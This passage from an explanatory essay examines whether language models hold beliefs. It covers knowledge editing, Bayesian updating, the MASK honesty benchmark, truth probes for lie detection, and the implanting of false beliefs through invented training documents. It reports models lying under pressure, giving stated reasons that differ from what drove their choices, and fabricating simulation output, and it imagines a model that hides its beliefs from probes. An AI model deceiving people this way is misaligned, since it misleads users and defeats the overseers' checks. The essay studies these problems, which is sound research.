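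That team generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about an artificial world, based on facts from the database Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely, so that where a person had studied, for instance, affected their likely occupation. The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 basic facts. They also built an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which calculated probabilities by counting how often each fact appeared.

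Then they ran 5,000 test cases. In each, they edited one fact in the model and compared its new probabilities with the ideal reasoner's. In one case they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner's best guess about her occupation moved from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not. The edits themselves nearly always worked, but where an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. Its probabilities for statements and their negations were also incoherent, about equally so before and after editing.

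Hofweber and colleagues give this experiment a surprisingly favourable reading. They say the model's probabilities seem to track the degree of incoherence in its training data, which "largely speaks in favor of rational norms being effective". But a good text predictor would track incoherence in its data anyway. Hase and colleagues also report that their model violated basic axioms of probability even before they edited it, and seemed not to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean.

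A more basic problem with using this model to test the theory is that it learned only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account its failures are arational. To test the theory properly, researchers would take two copies of such a model, reward one for true answers, and see whether its credences became more coherent than the other's. The experiment does show that when a small model was edited in one common way, the change did not carry through to its consequences. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

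### Updating on evidence

So far the norms have concerned credences held at one time. Bayesianism adds a norm about change, which is easiest to state for two rival hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and some new evidence e:

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If the evidence is three times as likely under h₁ as under h₂, the odds of h₁ against h₂ should triple. Hofweber and colleagues hold that this norm doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model to update on. People get evidence by perceiving things and by being told them, and models don't perceive. Developers can change a model's beliefs by editing or fine-tuning it, but the model isn't then responding to reasons. The resulting beliefs should still be coherent if the model aims at truth.

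They say little about the prompt, though receiving information in a prompt looks a lot like being told something. If a user writes that the meeting has moved to Thursday, the model will use this in its later answers without any change to its weights. Several groups have studied how well models update on such evidence.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence. Good evidence made the models more confident, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.93 to 0.86, though it should have made no difference. A passage that mixed correct evidence with sentences contradicting it raised confidence almost as much as the correct evidence alone. These figures are only a rough test of Bayesian updating, because they measure the model's confidence in whatever answer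 it gave, and the evidence sometimes changed that answer.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, kept the hypotheses fixed and tested only pre-trained models, with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, the model reads "I prefer reading social observers" and must then complete "My favourite author is", with Jane Austen and William Shakespeare among the candidates. The researchers used the probability the model gave to each author's admirers making that remark to calculate how far the odds should shift, and compared this with the actual shift. The predicted and actual shifts were more closely correlated in larger models (r = 0.906 between that correlation and the logarithm of model size). But every model shifted its odds too little, and even the best of those with listed figures shifted them less than half as far as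 it should have.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that these models have no beliefs and fall under no norm of rationality. The models' improvement needn't refute this view, because working out who is speaking helps a model predict what comes next, and a better predictor should be better at it. Here the model updates on evidence about the rest of the text. But the result means that updating in a roughly Bayesian way is poor evidence that a model aims at truth. Imran and colleagues also measured credences by the probability of the author's name, not by the MAC, and they say it is unclear whether this probability matches any belief the model would act on.

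More recent models can do far better when allowed to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented a world of eight protein types and six experiments, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and asked them to update as results came in. The models departed widely from Bayes' rule without reasoning but came close to the exact answer with it, and one identified the protein as well as an ideal reasoner would. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well when it could run code, but models that couldn't run code sometimes made up the simulation's output.

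A person can calculate in an exam what a Bayesian would conclude from stated probabilities without believing any of it, so this ability is different from revising one's own credences. The second task, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, came closer to testing such revision, because Filbry and colleagues checked each model's updates against its own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

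Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities for related events were coherent. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, almost every model broke each of the rules they tested in more than half the cases. When they asked within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. In a single chat, the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit. The MAC asks the model each question afresh, so it measures credences under the conditions that produced the most incoherence. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the incoherence between chats comes from the lack of any lasting shared representation. They recommend that AI systems doing science keep an explicit record of their current probabilities and carry it from one conversation to the next.

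## Honesty, lying and looking for beliefs inside a model

A chatbot is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. Suppose a chatbot's raters thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, and the chatbot came to believe this too. It would be honest but not truthful if it answered "Sydney", and truthful but not honest if it answered "Canberra" to mislead the user.

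Developers have sometimes confused honesty with accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide "accurate and factual information". A model can do better on such a test by learning more facts, without becoming more likely to say what it believes.

Hofweber and colleagues define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes. Saying something false, or not caring whether it is true, isn't enough. Their account seems to imply that a model trained only to predict text can neither lie nor be honest, because it has no beliefs for its words to contradict or match. They don't draw this conclusion themselves, but Ren and colleagues accept the general principle that something without beliefs can't lie. A pre-trained model can still mislead people, for instance by continuing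 the text of a fraudulent advertisement. Training a model for truthfulness would help make lying possible, because it may give the model beliefs that its answers can contradict.

### A model that always answers "no"

The MAC, which compares a model's probabilities of assent and dissent, measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", or belief as shown in the model's answers. They say the MAC will not work for models that have developed the ability to lie. Suppose a model represents p as true, and that state guides much of its behavior, but when asked about p it answers "no" with probability 0.95 and "yes" with probability 0.05. The MAC assigns it a credence of 0.05 in p. If the model lies just as reliably about not-p, the MAC assigns it a credence of 0.95 in not-p. The two credences add up to 1, so they pass a coherence check, and the model appears to sincerely believe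 not-p.

If the formula defined credence for every model, this model would have a low credence in p and wouldn't be lying. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the formula fails here, so they are treating credence as something the formula can measure incorrectly. The formula is then reliable only for models that answer sincerely, and finding out whether a model does so requires other evidence of what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces, and they don't try to.

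We can compare people's words with their actions. Someone who insists that the ice is safe but won't walk on it probably doesn't believe it. A model's choices can provide similar evidence, though they too usually come as text. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) compares the beliefs that models state with the decisions they make, and collects them in separate conversations so that stating a belief can't influence the decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles and say which attribute mattered most. The choices were predictable, but the stated reasons only imperfectly matched what drove the choices. Such a mismatch need not be a lie, since people are often wrong about their own reasons too.

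### Answers with and without pressure

MASK is a set of 1,500 test cases that Ren and colleagues designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each case has a proposition with a known answer, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false about it. The prompt might ask for a press statement that would be more persuasive with the wrong figure. It must not offer new evidence, since that could change what the model believes.

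The researchers also ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. If the answers disagree, they conclude that the model has no belief about the proposition and can't lie about it.

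Among ten well-known models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Many of the other responses were evasive, and no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the second result, because smaller models contradict themselves more often on the neutral questions, which leaves fewer cases in which they can be counted as lying. Ren and colleagues leave such cases out of some of their analyses.

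The benchmark therefore measures revealed belief, but under conditions where the model has no obvious reason to lie. This improves on the MAC for models that lie only under pressure, but the model that always answers "no" would still pass as honest. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to take it out of its role, whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. This agreement makes it less likely that the benchmark is only detecting confusion, but the check again relies on the model's own answers.

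Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend someone to accept the statement as true. They build this intention into the scenarios and do not check whether the model has it. They avoid obvious fiction and role-play, but a model that writes a false press statement on request may still be closer to writing lines for a character than to asserting anything itself.

### Probes and the four criteria

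Another approach is to look for the belief inside the model with a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, such as the vector for the last token at one layer, but not the prompt. To build one, researchers usually run many true and false statements through the model, record the numbers, and train the probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim they are thinking about.

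*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that distinguished plainly true from plainly false statements with 94% accuracy. So a model that gives a wrong answer may still have represented the right one partway through its processing. A good probe of the model that always answers "no" would classify p as true.

A probe's results depend largely on what it learned to predict. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a model's "belief" is the answer it will eventually give, and one type of probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy. A probe like that would predict the lying model's answer, "no", rather than detect what the model believes.

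Even a probe trained to detect truth may detect something else. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann examined two published methods. One, trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", was more than 80% accurate on similar sentences. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to the test, its accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the training had included some negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein responded to such failures with four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

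The first is accuracy, which means the representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. But researchers can test this only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires that a sentence and its negation get opposite readings, that paraphrases get the same reading, and that the method also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". One can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two claims should get opposite readings. The other method that Levinstein and Herrmann examined relied mainly on coherence, and it too failed on negations. Many properties besides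 truth are coherent, including being true according to a particular story.

They use "uniformity" to mean that the same way of reading the model should work for different subjects, from cities to numbers. They admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience, since a model could keep track of the truth differently in each subject. But without uniformity, we could learn little from a probe trained on known facts about what the model believes on questions whose answers we don't know, which is where a lie detector would be most useful.

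The last criterion, use, requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Shifting its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should make its advice worse. A similar test might expose the lying model. If it lies by reversing what it believes, then shifting its representation of p from true to false should change its answer from "no" to "yes", whereas the same shift would change an honest model's answer from "yes" to "no".

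These criteria partly conflict with Hofweber and colleagues' account. They treat truth and coherence as standards that a belief can fail to meet, and deliberately keep coherence out of their definition of credence. Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy and coherence to decide whether something is worth calling a belief. They don't require perfection, so the two approaches will often agree. But if a model's representations were very inaccurate and incoherent, Hofweber and colleagues could call the model a deeply irrational believer, while Herrmann and Levinstein would doubt that it had beliefs.

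Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers they receive. Some probes read the main vector passed between layers, and others read individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their internal states along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. When the training data was diverse, the direction for truth was consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results for individual heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which identifies mental states by the role they play.

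Levinstein had been less optimistic a few months earlier. According to *Ben Levinstein / Belief and trust in AI* (2026), the University of Maryland's announcement of his February talk, he argues that current methods fail the criteria for both conceptual and empirical reasons. The disagreement may partly be about how much coherence is enough. It may also be about use, because an intervention can change a model's answers, for example by making it more cautious, without showing that the altered state was working as a belief. But poor results from a linear probe can underestimate what a model represents. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe predicted the model's answers with only 32% accuracy, while the other type of probe reached 88%.

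### How deeply models hold implanted beliefs

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

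They first tested whether the model applied the claim when nobody had mentioned it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the model, either by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Direct edits did poorly throughout. Models given the claims in a prompt applied them widely but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on the documents mostly kept them, and some tried to persuade the opposing model, though claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models specially trained to adopt whatever facts a prompt listed did better than ordinary prompted models, but still gave up those facts under repeated challenge.

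Ordinary truth probes did not detect this difference. They mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, both in prompted models and in those trained on documents. Such a probe may therefore detect what the model is treating as true in the current conversation, even if the model might abandon it a few turns later. This complicates lie detection, since a model that adopts a role under pressure may also temporarily treat the role's claims as true.

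Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false. These probes picked out most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones implanted through document training. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe's ability to pick out a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might have picked up on that.

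They measure depth of belief, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pre-training. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, pre-training alone doesn't produce beliefs, so an implanted claim wouldn't count as a belief just because it behaves like a pre-trained one. They accept that further training can give a model a new belief, but it is unclear whether truth is still the standard for the states created by training on deliberately false documents.

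### What safety work needs to know

If what counts as a belief depends partly on a model's history, a probe alone cannot show whether a model has beliefs, because two models with identical weights but different purposes would give the same readings. Herrmann and Levinstein's approach suggests that this may not matter much for safety, which mainly depends on understanding the states that track the world and guide behaviour. They imagine a model that interviews job applicants. If it rejects people because of their race and then gives other reasons, the employer needs to know what produced the decision, whatever the purpose of the training. This seems right for detecting deception, but the training history would still be useful evidence, for instance about whether a model is likely to correct a false representation or keep it because it earns a reward.

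Besides catching lies, Hofweber wants to know whether our usual way of explaining and predicting people would work on a model at all. McIntyre's profile describes him as calm about how little anyone understands about what goes on inside AI systems, though he expects the question to become more pressing. "We might have a truly alien form of intelligence," he says there, and he hopes studying it could help us understand "what is significant about being human".

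Hofweber and colleagues are fairly hopeful that models will not be so alien. They conclude that even if we don't know how coherent models are, we can at least use representational states to explain and predict what they do, as we do with people. But incoherence makes this much harder. One of Slocum and colleagues' models learned a false inverse cube law of gravity, which it used to solve physics problems but could identify as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Simply asking the model what it believed about gravity would not be enough to tell which law it would use to plan a spacecraft's route. Beliefs also predict little without goals. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs are useful both for telling the truth and for deceiving people. Even a complete list of a model's beliefs therefore would not tell us whether it was going to lie. Hofweber and colleagues leave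 desires and intentions for later work.
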